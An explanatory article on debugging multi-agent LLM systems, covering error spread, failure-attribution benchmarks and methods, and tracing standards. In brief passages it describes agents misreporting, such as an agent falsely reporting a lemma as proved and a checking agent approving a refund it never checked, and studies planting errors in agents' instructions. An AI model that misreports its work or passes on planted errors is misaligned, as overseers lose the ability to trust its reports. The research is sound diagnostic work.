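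False statements can spread because agents repeat them, whereas omissions only lose information. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a traceable error in the first agent's instructions and measured the share of agents that adopted it. In chains of agents, the share rose with each step. The study's model also predicts that repetition makes an error more convincing. If each colleague who repeats a false claim has an independent 30% chance of persuading an agent, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 30% with one colleague to about 66% (1 − 0.7³) with three. An error planted in an agent's instructions may spread more easily than one that arises by accident, since models are trained to follow instructions.

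### One agent or several?

These losses are an argument for not dividing the work at all. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), written for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, makes that case. In its example, an orchestrator is building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One agent, asked for the background, builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. Another, asked for the bird, builds one that moves wrongly. A third agent then has to combine them.

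Copying the original request to both agents isn't enough, because earlier conversation and tool results may affect what the request means. Yan therefore recommended sharing full traces. Even then, agents working at the same time can't see each other's choices, and every action involves unwritten decisions that can conflict. Two agents may draw in different styles, for example. His default was a single agent working in sequence, with a second model to compress the history when it grows too long.

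A day later, Anthropic published *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which makes the case for several agents. It describes a lead agent that plans a search and sends out subagents to work in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 leading and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal research test. One task was to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The subagents could divide the companies among themselves, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

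In early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system, the lead agent gave subagents only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and clear limits to its task.

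The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks were a poor fit for multi-agent systems because they have fewer parts that agents can do in parallel, and Yan accepted subagents that only answer questions. Searching is safer to divide among agents than writing, because two agents can read the same page without interfering with each other.

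Part of Anthropic's gain may come from using more tokens. Its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A fair comparison has to allow both designs the same number of tokens.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using 260 configurations with the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. In independent teams, the agents work separately and a final step combines their results. Centralised teams have an orchestrator, agents in decentralised teams exchange messages directly, and hybrid teams combine the two.

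The results depended on the task. A centralised team outperformed the single agent by 80.8% in financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than the single agent. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded in more than about 45% of cases. The statistical model behind these patterns explains only 37% of the variation in performance, but it correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the configurations not used to fit it.

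Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times, because the orchestrator could catch mistakes before combining the results. They call the measure "trace-level", which suggests that it concerns errors inside the runs. It can't be a ratio of task failure rates, because if a single agent failed more than 6% of its tasks, a team that failed 17.2 times as often would fail more than 100%.

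*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simpler model of failed tasks, in which n agents each do one part of a task, each fails with probability p, and one uncorrected error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. With three agents and p = 0.1, that is 27%. If an orchestrator catches and corrects 80% of errors, p falls to 0.02 and the team fails in about 6% of cases, compared with 10% for one uncorrected agent doing one part. The benefit shrinks if the orchestrator makes the same mistakes as the agents it checks.

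By April 2026, Cognition had changed its position. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that Devin now works with other agents, usually with only one of them writing. A reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, and about 58% of these bugs are severe. The reviewer works best when it starts without Devin's context, an exception to the earlier rule about sharing everything. A short context leaves less to distract it, and a reviewer that hasn't read the user's instructions may question a mistake that came from them. Devin then has to decide which findings fit what the user asked for.

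A manager agent can also divide larger tasks among several copies of Devin. Cognition found that managers assumed the copies had information they had never been sent, and that copies didn't share discoveries that mattered to the others unless developers had specifically set this up. These are one company's observations about its own product, without a controlled comparison, but they match the omissions and unasked questions in MAST.

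### Work that a program can check

Large teams of agents have nevertheless completed big projects, including a web browser with 200,000 lines of code and a C compiler with 100,000. Yan points out that, unlike most software, such projects have a simple success criterion that a program can verify. If one agent misunderstands another and breaks the compiler, a test program no longer compiles, and the agents receive an error that doesn't depend on any agent's report.

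Formal mathematics has an even stricter check. Agents can write proofs in a language such as Lean, in which a proof checker verifies every step. If one agent proves a lemma only for positive numbers but tells another that it holds for all numbers, the second agent may believe it, but the checker will reject any proof that applies the lemma to a negative number. It will also reject a lemma that an agent has falsely reported as finished. Many agents can therefore divide a long proof without relying on each other's summaries, although misunderstandings can still waste time. A person has to read the formal theorem statement, because the checker can't verify that it means what the mathematician intended.

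No program can verify a whole refund case in this way, but a harness that enforces the 60-day limit before every payment would stop the 75-day-old refund, regardless of what the three agents had told each other.

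## Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

A harness that enforces the 60-day limit blocks the refund of a 75-day-old order, but the developer still doesn't know which agent or handoff to repair. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. A step is one action by one agent, such as a message or a tool call. Doing this by hand often takes several minutes to tens of minutes per run, according to *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026). Since 2025, researchers have been trying to automate failure attribution with language models.

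### Two definitions of the responsible step

Suppose the developer adds a checking agent to the three-agent system and gives it access to the order record. A customer asks for a refund on faulty headphones, and the run fails like this:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Triage | Asks the customer for the order number |
| 2 | Triage | Looks up the order, which is 75 days old |
| 3 | Triage | Writes a summary that leaves out the purchase date |
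| 4 | Policy | Looks up the rule, which allows 60 days for faulty goods |
| 5 | Policy | Sends the summary and the rule to the checking agent |
| 6 | Checking | Approves the refund without opening the order record |
| 7 | Payments | Pays the refund |

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the decisive error, which is the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

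t* = min { t : Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

Here Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step t. In the example, the decisive error is step 3, assuming the checking agent compares the date with the limit whenever it has both. Correcting step 6 would also have prevented the refund, but step 3 came first.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different definition for their benchmark TraceElephant, published in April 2026. They look for the earliest step after which every possible continuation c fails:

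t* = min { t : Z(τ₁…τₜ followed by c) = 1 for every c }

Chen and colleagues would choose step 6, where the checking agent could have opened the order record and the run could still have succeeded despite step 3. In their example, an agent invents a fact, a verifier misses the error two steps later, and they hold the verifier responsible.

A developer using the first definition would try to repair the triage agent's summaries, while one using the second would try to repair the checking agent. A method that chooses step 3 would also be right under one definition and wrong under the other, so scores from the two datasets aren't directly comparable.

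Taken literally, the second definition rarely fits a system that behaves randomly. The softmax formula gives every token a probability above zero, so even after step 6 the payments agent might occasionally ask for the purchase date or hand the case to the staff. If even one such continuation is possible, failure isn't inevitable until step 7, when the money leaves the account. The strict definition would thus tend to select the last step of a run, or an action that nobody can undo. Chen and colleagues arrive at step 6 because they add a rule that attributes the failure to an agent if its explicit job is to catch earlier mistakes and it misses one.

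A developer could estimate the probability of a correct decision after each step instead of looking for the step that made failure inevitable. Suppose that repeated runs from each point reach a correct decision 90% of the time after step 2, 30% after step 3, 1% after step 6 and never after step 7. The two large drops, of 60 and 29 points, identify both the omission and the missed check.

The first definition also needs interpretation. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) states it formally: a step is decisive if some replacement for it would have made the run succeed. By that test, even step 1 could qualify, since the triage agent could have written "Refuse any order older than 60 days" instead of asking for the order number. Annotators therefore also have to decide whether a step was a mistake. The paper's guideline counts a step as an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction,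 not while it is still exploring several hypotheses.

### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks require web research and general reasoning. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of agents for the task. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system whose developers designed the team by hand. CaptainAgent's teams took 8.7 steps on average and Magentic-One took 51.6. For each run, human annotators recorded the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason for the failure.

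The researchers tested three ways of using a language model to find the error:

- In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
- In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and decides after each whether the decisive error has just occurred. The search ends at the first yes.
- In binary search, it decides which half of the trace contains the error, then divides that half again. A trace of 64 steps takes six decisions, but one wrong decision puts the right step out of reach.

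The table gives the results with GPT-4o, which is now an old model, when it didn't know the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Shorter runs: agent | Shorter runs: step | Longer runs: agent | Longer runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

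On the shorter runs, all three methods found the step less often than random guessing would. Reading the whole run at once was best for finding the agent, probably because the model could compare the agents' behaviour.

The all-at-once method found the agent that caused the failure in 53.5% of cases, and the step-by-step method found the step in 14.2%. Each figure is an average over four settings, which cover shorter and longer runs, with and without the correct answer. Later papers often report both figures as the results of a single best method.

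### Attributors trained on planted errors

AgenTracer is a small model trained to identify the agent and step that caused a failure. According to Jiang and colleagues, its training examples come from replaying runs with changes and from planting errors in runs. Planting errors saves labelling work because whoever plants an error already knows its agent and step.

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program that represents each step by its words and letter sequences and learns to rank the faulty step above the others in the same run. It found the exact step in 90.9% of 6,257 runs with planted errors, but in only 27.1% of 218 natural failures from TraceElephant. Part of this gap arises because the natural runs were longer, averaging 27 steps against 6, and because the program had far fewer natural failures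 to learn from. Still, a program that only matches words and letters can hardly follow an agent's reasoning, so its 90.9% accuracy suggests that planted errors often differ from the surrounding text in recognisable ways.

Published scores for trained attributors also warrant caution. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce AgenTracer and three other methods that had no runnable public code, but couldn't match the results in the original papers.

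### Following an error through the run

Other methods first build a dependency graph, which records the earlier steps that each step took information from. In the refund example, the payment depended on the approval, which depended on the policy agent's message, which contained the triage agent's summary. The model can then trace the failure backwards through the graph and leave out unrelated steps.

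Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use such a graph in a method called EMFA. A language model traces the information behind the final failure back to its origins, then works forward, marking where each mistake entered the run and where an agent passed it on, changed it or corrected it. A separate search looks for loops where agents repeat an action without progress. The two searches produce at most four suspected steps. For each, the model judges whether a minimal repair would have prevented the failure, but the method does not rerun the agents to test this.

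EMFA's search for loops and its analysis of how errors spread both improve its accuracy. On the shorter runs of Who&When, the full method found the step that caused the failure in 50.0% of cases, compared with 33.3% without the search and 13.5% without the analysis. That result used GPT-4o. With three open-weight models, including the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, EMFA reached about 40%. Its prompts and rules may be closely fitted to GPT-4o.

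*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter condition for linking two steps. The model must judge that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. DCFA then simulates corrections to the steps around the most likely cause and estimates how much closer each correction brings the result to the correct answer. It takes about 300 seconds per run, compared with 15 for reading the trace all at once. Most of that time is spent on the simulated corrections, which raised average step accuracy only from 30.1% to 32.7%.

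AgentRx uses constraint checking, which compares the trace with rules that a run should obey. In the refund system, one rule might be that an agent has to open the order record before approving a refund, and checking the trace against it would flag step 6. Constraint checking can't find a mistake that no rule covers, and a broken rule isn't always the cause of the failure. Duan and colleagues mention a version of AgentRx that first predicts the critical step and then classifies the error in it.

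### The best results by late 2026

Newer models have improved attribution about as much as these specialised methods have. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues simply prompted several commercial models to find the error. The table compares their results with those of the specialised methods on the same dataset. The DCFA paper reports only step accuracy.

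| Method | Shorter runs: agent | Shorter runs: step | Longer runs: agent | Longer runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | 63.7% | 37.3% | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| DCFA with DeepSeek-R1 | – | 53.2% | – | 22.4% |
| DCFA with GPT-5 | – | 47.6% | – | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
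| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The best methods therefore find the exact step in about half of the shorter runs and in a third to two fifths of the longer ones. The ranking of these methods is uncertain. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test on half the dataset, 63 shorter and 28 longer runs, in which case one longer run would change the result by 3.6 points. DCFA uses the correct answer to the task, which a developer often doesn't have, while EMFA works without it. Who&When has also been public since May 2025, so newer models may have been trained on its labels.

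In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the five commercial models found the step that caused the failure much more often than the seven small open models did. The commercial models found it in 43 to 52% of the shorter runs and 25 to 39% of the longer ones, compared with 8 to 22% and at most 11% for the small models. Zheng and colleagues still conclude that larger models alone won't solve the problem, partly because accuracy didn't rise steadily with size among the small models.

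### Messages alone and full traces

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. In the refund example, a developer who sees only the outputs knows that the payments agent paid, but can't tell whether it ignored the purchase date or never received it because of an earlier error. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 runs and concluded that a developer couldn't reliably identify the error from the outputs alone in at least 21% of them.

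Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures with complete traces. They come from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-agent, a coding agent that works alone. For the single agent, the annotators identified a responsible component, such as planning or tool use, instead of another agent. Besides the inputs and outputs of each step, the traces include descriptions of the system, its agents' prompts and its tools. The researchers gave GPT-4o tools for opening individual steps and then removed parts of the trace:

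| Information available | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system's description | 57% | 23% |
| Without the inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports a 76% gain in step accuracy, but this is relative to the 17% achieved without inputs or descriptions, and the absolute gain is 13 percentage points. This is still good evidence for recording inputs, because the runs, model and method were the same in each test. It also suggests that part of the low accuracy on Who&When comes from missing information. Even with the full trace, GPT-4o missed the step that caused the failure in 70% of cases, although it was given the correct answer or the test results. Without the answer or test results, its step accuracy was 26.1%.

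More information doesn't help every method equally. On TraceElephant, models found the step that caused the failure in 28.1% of cases when they read the whole trace at once, 16.7% when they read it step by step, and 12.9% when they used binary search. Chen and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step prompts became too long for the model to use well. Letting the model open the steps it needs avoids some of this problem.

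### Why long runs are harder

According to the DCFA study's summary of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, step accuracy fell from around 15% for traces of about 10 steps to almost zero for those near 100. Some decline is unavoidable, because a random guess is right 10% of the time with 10 steps and 1% with 100. Relative to chance, EMFA did better on the longer runs of Who&When, where its 32.8% accuracy was about eight times the chance level, than on the shorter runs, where its 50.0% was less than three times chance. But a developer cares more about accuracy itself, which was lower on the longer runs.

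Chen and colleagues found that early errors were harder to locate in Magentic-One's failures. They divided the failures into three equal groups by when the responsible step occurred, and step accuracy was 8% in the earliest group, 19% in the middle one and 52% in the latest. An early mistake, such as dividing the task badly, may have no visible effect until much later, whereas a late one often contradicts something nearby in the trace. They found no such trend for CaptainAgent or SWE-agent, so how hard early errors are to locate may depend on how a system plans its work.

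Text returned by tools makes up over 70% of the trace in coding runs, according to a figure cited in the TrajAudit study, and much of it is source code and file listings unrelated to the failure. TrajAudit hides most of this text but keeps entries with words like "fail" or "exception". A language model uses the failed test to decide where to look first, and an investigating agent can reopen anything hidden. On 102 failed coding runs, TrajAudit found the exact step in 22 more runs than the best competing method without a reference solution, and in 11 more with one.

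### What small models encode but don't answer

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model has failed to detect the error. Zheng and colleagues investigated this by examining the hidden states of seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each step and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that turns those numbers into one score:

s = w · x + b

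Here x is the hidden state, adjusted to a common scale, and w and b are values learned from runs with known errors. The probe's prediction is the step with the highest score.

The probes did much better than the models' own answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the best prompt found the step in 14.3% of the shorter runs, while the probe found it in 47.6%. On the longer runs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap", meaning that the models contain information about the error that they don't use in their answers.

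The comparison favours the probes, because they learned from labelled runs in the same dataset while the prompted models had no examples. A probe could learn that annotators often choose early steps or a certain kind of agent. This would raise its accuracy without showing that the model had recognised the mistake. The researchers also trained probes at two points in every layer, but don't explain how they chose the one whose score they report. If they chose it by its results on the test runs, the scores are too high.

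Their second experiment tested whether the information could change the model's answer. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that select which earlier tokens to draw on. The researchers looked for heads that often attended most to the faulty step, then used up to five of them to vote on the faulty step in each new run. They then strengthened the signal for the winning step in the heads that influence the model's answer. This procedure, called grafting, raised step accuracy above that of the best prompt for all seven models, on both shorter and longer runs.

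Grafting shows that the internal signal can improve the answer, which the probes alone could not show. But it also uses labelled runs to select the heads, and it sometimes reduced agent accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B on the longer runs, agent accuracy fell from 64.3% with the best prompt to 32.1% with grafting. Both methods need access to the model's internal states, so developers can't use them with closed models. It is unknown whether the large commercial models have a similar gap.

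### Testing a suspected step

The methods so far identify only a suspected cause. A developer can test it by changing the suspected step and letting the agents continue from there. DoVer uses interventions of this kind to verify hypotheses about a failure.

The result needs a comparison. Suppose the developer adds the purchase date to the triage agent's summary at step 3, lets the agents continue ten times, and gets the right decision in seven runs. It would be wrong to credit the correction with all seven. The agents behave randomly, and the checking agent may sometimes open the order record without any help. The developer therefore also resumes the run ten times from the same point with the faulty summary unchanged, and gets the right decision twice. The estimated effect of the correction is

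P(success with the correction) − P(success without it) = 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5

The developer can't use the original failure as the comparison, because they selected that run for having failed. If resuming without the correction had also given seven successes, the correction's effect would be zero, and the original failure would have been bad luck after step 3. Three of the ten corrected runs still failed, and those failures must have some other cause.

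With ten runs in each group, the estimate is rough. Its standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3/10 + 0.2 × 0.8/10) ≈ 0.19

so an approximate 95% interval extends from 0.12 to 0.88. With 50 runs in each group and the same success rates, it would extend from 0.33 to 0.67.

If the developer replaces the summary with "This order is too old, so refuse the refund", the run will probably succeed, but the result is misleading because the new text supplies the answer. A fair correction contains only what the agent could have written at that step, so here it would add just the missing date.

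TrajAudit checked its labels by correcting the labelled step in 30 of its 102 failed coding runs, chosen at random, and letting the agent continue. The corrections were made without consulting the reference solution, and all 30 runs then succeeded. This is strong evidence that the corrections worked, but the paper describes no comparison with runs resumed unchanged. TrajAudit also kept only runs that failed exactly one test, and some of these may have been close enough to success for a second attempt to work. Nor does the check show that the labelled step was the earliest decisive error, since that would require testing the earlier steps too.

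Chen and colleagues automated a more limited test. Their method picks up to three suspected steps and predicts what the agent should have done at each. It replays the run to that point, changes the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake, and checks whether the next three steps improve. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. They didn't let the runs finish, because many failures came from the system's overall design, so correcting one step often wouldn't have saved the task. The test can show that an agent behaves better for a few steps, but not that the mistake caused the final failure.

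Some steps can't be tested on the live system. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can't take back an email or restore a deleted file, so it can't make repeated attempts from the same point. To test such steps, the developer of the refund agent would need a copy of the order database and a payment tool that moves no money.

Oh and colleagues propose a score that needs no re-running. It compares two versions of a model, one before and one after reinforcement learning:

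A(s, a) = β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the later and earlier versions of the model give to action a in situation s, and β is a positive constant from the training. If the earlier version gives an action a probability of 10% and the later one 2%, the logarithm is about −1.6, a sign that training discouraged such actions. The researchers prove that, for an optimally trained model, the score equals the action's advantage, which is how much better or worse its expected result is than the model's average in that situation. Real models are not optimally trained, but on Who&When the score's step accuracy came close to that of a method trained for attribution. Computing the score requires both versions of the model, which few providers publish.

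### Doubtful labels and several causes

All these accuracy figures are calculated by taking the annotators' choice as correct, but the annotators were often unsure. Who&When's annotators had doubts about 15 to 30% of their labels. Agreement between TraceElephant's annotators before discussion was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step (Krippendorff's alpha). TrajAudit's two annotators reached 0.78 on the step, measured with Cohen's kappa, which has a similar scale.

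In each study, the annotators then discussed the doubtful cases and agreed on one answer. This made the labels consistent, but the cases remained ambiguous. A model that chose the step one expert originally preferred would be marked wrong if the group settled on another. Perfect accuracy is therefore an unrealistic target, although the accuracy of the best current methods is well below the rate at which experts agree.

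Some of the disagreement arises because a failure can have several causes. In one Who&When run, the task was to find the character missing from a program in the language Unlambda. The system answered "k", but the right answer was a backtick. At step 8, a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators. At step 9, the orchestrator passed them on without checking, and at step 12, another agent made up a solution from them. According to the DCFA study, correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped but wouldn't have been enough, and correcting step 12 would have helped most. For such cases, the study defines the decisive error as the one whose correction reduces the failure most.

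That definition can also fail. Suppose the triage agent leaves out the purchase date, and the policy agent wrongly reports a limit of 90 days instead of 60. This time, there is no checking agent, and the payments agent pays unless it can see that an order is too old:

| Correction | What the payments agent receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | No date, 90-day limit | Pays |
| Date only | 75 days, 90-day limit | Pays |
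| Limit only | No date, 60-day limit | Pays |
| Both | 75 days, 60-day limit | Refuses |

Neither correction has any effect alone, so neither mistake is a decisive error under the first definition, and both score zero under DCFA's definition. In practice, DCFA corrects the steps in order and credits each one with the improvement it adds. It would give all the credit to the policy agent's mistake and none to the triage agent's, because correcting the date changes nothing until the policy agent's mistake is also corrected. If the policy agent had acted first, the result would be reversed.

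TrajAudit avoided many such cases by leaving out runs that failed more than one test, which reduced its collection from 364 runs to 102. A developer can't leave out failures this way. As with lines in a prompt, the next test is to change two steps together, but a 50-step run has 1,225 pairs, so the developer has to choose which pairs to test by reading the trace. They could, for example, list every fact the payments agent needed and find where each was lost or changed.

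## Recording, replaying and comparing runs

To find where the purchase date was lost, a developer needs a record of what each agent received. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with five Microsoft developers, who printed their agents' messages to a console, saved them as one text file and read it afterwards. Such a file doesn't show what else was in an agent's context when it acted.

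### What to record

For each model call, the developer should save the exact input the harness assembled, including the system prompt, the tool schemas in their order, the history and any retrieved documents. The developer's own prompt file isn't enough, as the Grok incident showed. The record should also include the full model version name, the settings and the complete output. For each tool call, it should include the arguments, the result, and any errors and retries.

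*Observability, Debugging & Robustness*, an online survey of agent tools, recommends labelling each trace with the prompt version and a hash of the agent's configuration. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if any part of the text changes. If refunds start going wrong on a Tuesday, the developer can use the hashes to check whether the configuration changed that day.

The record must also link each message to whatever caused it. Timestamps can't do this reliably when several agents work in parallel, because their messages interleave.

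### The refund as a tree of spans

Tracing software divides a run into spans. A span covers one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, and stores its start and end times and other details. All spans in a run have the same trace ID. Each also has its own span ID and the ID of its parent, the span of the operation that started it, so the spans form a tree.

The table below shows the wrong refund of the 75-day-old order, leaving out two routine model calls. In this system, an ordinary program starts the three agents in turn.

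| Span | Parent | Operation | Date in input | Date in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Whole run | no | no |
| 2 | 1 | Triage agent | no | no |
| 3 | 2 | Model requests `look_up_order` | no | no |
| 4 | 2 | `look_up_order` returns the order | no | yes |
| 5 | 2 | Model writes the summary | yes | no |
| 6 | 1 | Policy agent | no | no |
| 7 | 6 | `check_policy` returns the 60-day rule | no | no |
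| 8 | 6 | Model adds the rule to the summary | no | no |
| 9 | 1 | Payments agent | no | no |
| 10 | 9 | Model requests `issue_refund` | no | no |
| 11 | 9 | `issue_refund` pays the customer | no | no |

The date first appears in the output of span 4. The triage agent's model receives it in span 5 and leaves it out of the summary. If the summary had contained the date but the input of span 8 had not, the developer would look for a fault in the handoff. If the date had reached span 10, the payments agent would have ignored or misread it. A simple text search can miss a fact like this, because the database may return "2026-09-20" while an agent writes "75 days ago".

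The parent IDs show that the same program started all three agents, but not that the text written in span 5 became part of span 8's input, so the developer can't trace the date from them alone. The developer can record this link by giving every message an ID and storing that ID in both the span that produced the message and the span that received it.

### Common names for spans

Developers can combine traces from different companies' software only if the traces use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, has been developing such names for generative AI. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for a model call and name it after the operation and the model. A companion document covers agents.

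These conventions are still unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes for generative AI in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 replaced the name `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the old name can miss newer traces. Release 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and 1.41 added an operation for running a whole workflow. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. The conventions still had the status "Development". The company Arize also has a second set of names, OpenInference.

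For privacy and cost reasons, OpenTelemetry's conventions recommend leaving out prompts and outputs unless the developer chooses to record them. With that default, a trace of the refund would contain all 11 spans, with their durations and token counts, but not the text the developer needs to fill in the last two columns.

### Passing the trace ID to another system

When an agent calls a tool on another server, it has to send the trace ID with the request, or the server starts a new trace. The W3C standard *Trace Context* defines the format. According to DZone, its main field, `traceparent`, contains a version number, a 16-byte trace ID, the 8-byte ID of the calling span and some flags. The server makes the calling span the parent of its own span.

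The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 fixes this field's place in a part of the request called `_meta`. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists this among the minor changes, and some software already worked that way. A common name matters because, according to Model Context Protocol's design document for the change, the trace would break if one program wrote `traceparent` and another looked for `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`. When every program involved supports the convention, a tool call and everything the server does to answer it can appear in one tree.

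Developers still have to set this up. Langfuse, which makes tracing software, notes that an MCP client and server produce separate traces by default. The official MCP library for Ruby passes the fields through unchanged, but developers have to connect them to tracing software themselves.

The same specification removed sessions, which let a server remember earlier calls without the model seeing what it remembered. A server that needs to remember a shopping basket can now return a basket ID, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers prefer this because the model can see the ID and reason about it. The change also helps with debugging, since any trace that records arguments will include the ID. The basket's contents stay on the server, so the developer has to record separately what they were at the time of the call.

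Agents from different developers can exchange messages through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). A2A's documentation recommends sending the trace ID in the headers of the web request, and the agent framework AG2 does this. Splunk's tracing software puts it in the message's metadata instead. If the sender uses one place and the receiver checks only the other, the run is recorded as two separate traces. A program that forwards requests between agents can also split the trace. In a proposed fix for the agent platform kagent, the developer syn-zhu (2026) reports that kagent's controller dropped the headers, including `traceparent`, when it forwarded requests.

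### Other organisations and shared files

Suppose the payments agent belongs to the shop's payment provider. A2A lets agents work together without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. The two companies can use the same trace ID, but spans 9 to 11 stay in the provider's storage. The shop can check whether the message it sent contains the date. If the date is missing, the fault arose on the shop's side. If the date is there, the shop has to ask the provider what happened next, and the trace ID helps the provider find the right run.

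*A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes an optional A2A extension that can return part of the missing record. A remote agent that supports it can send back a list of its tool calls and its calls to other agents, which the caller can place inside its own trace. The list covers the requests the agent made, so it might include the call to `issue_refund` without the context that led to it. A different extension, published by Aion, sends trace IDs in one direction only and relies on shared storage to combine the spans, but separate companies may not have shared storage.

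Shared files break the chain of calls in a trace, even inside one company. If the triage agent writes its summary to a file and the payments agent reads it an hour later, neither agent has called the other, so there is no request to carry a trace ID. The trace contains a write and a read of `summary.txt`, but another agent may have changed the file in between. If the developer records a hash of the contents at every read and write, matching hashes show that a read returned the same text as an earlier write, and the two spans can be linked. Saving the old versions as well lets the developer see what changed.

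### Replaying the record or resuming the run

In a replay from recorded outputs, the harness runs again but receives the stored result whenever it would call a model or a tool. No model runs, so rounding, sampling and server load can't change the result, and the failure recurs every time. This is especially useful for rare failures. If a task fails in one run out of ten, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten new runs will all succeed.

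A replay of this kind can help developers fix ordinary code. In the PraisonAI case, where the software added the user's message too late, a developer could correct the order, replay the run and check whether the message now reached the agent's input. The replay couldn't show how the agent would respond to the corrected input, because the stored response was generated from the old one.

For the same reason, the developer can't use recorded outputs to test a new prompt. If the developer tells the triage agent always to include the purchase date, the replay will still return the old summary, which lacks the date. Replay software should therefore compare each new request with the stored one and stop, or at least warn the developer, when they differ.

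To test the new prompt, the developer has to resume the run from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the system's state at one step, and let the models generate new outputs. In the refund run, the checkpoint would come just before span 5. It has to include each agent's context and the state of its tools.

Fresh outputs vary, so one success proves little. Suppose the unchanged system fails in 10% of runs resumed from this checkpoint. Even if the new prompt has no effect, ten resumed runs have a 35% chance of all succeeding. That chance falls below 5% only with 29 or more runs. The developer also needs the comparison with unchanged runs described in the section on failure attribution.

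Developers can combine the two methods by using fresh model outputs with stored tool results. If the model looks up the same order again, the harness returns the recorded answer without querying the database. If the model makes a call that isn't in the record, such as a search for the customer's other orders, the developer needs a working or simulated tool to answer it.

### Editing a message and resuming

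Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger because the developers they interviewed usually had to restart a run from the beginning to test any change. The tool saves every agent's state before the system processes each message, so a user can edit an old message and resume from there. It displays the new branch beside the original run.

The researchers tested it on two failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of five agents. The runs contained 71 and 90 messages. In one task, the agents had to find how many at-bats the New York Yankee with the most walks had in the 1977 season. In the other, they had to find which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east.

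Six participants looked for errors in two tasks, with 15 minutes for each. They used the full version of AGDebugger for one task and a version without resets or the overview for the other. They spent about ten minutes reading before their first edit. Five of the six preferred the full version, but the error descriptions were equally good with both, so seeing the messages was apparently enough for finding errors.

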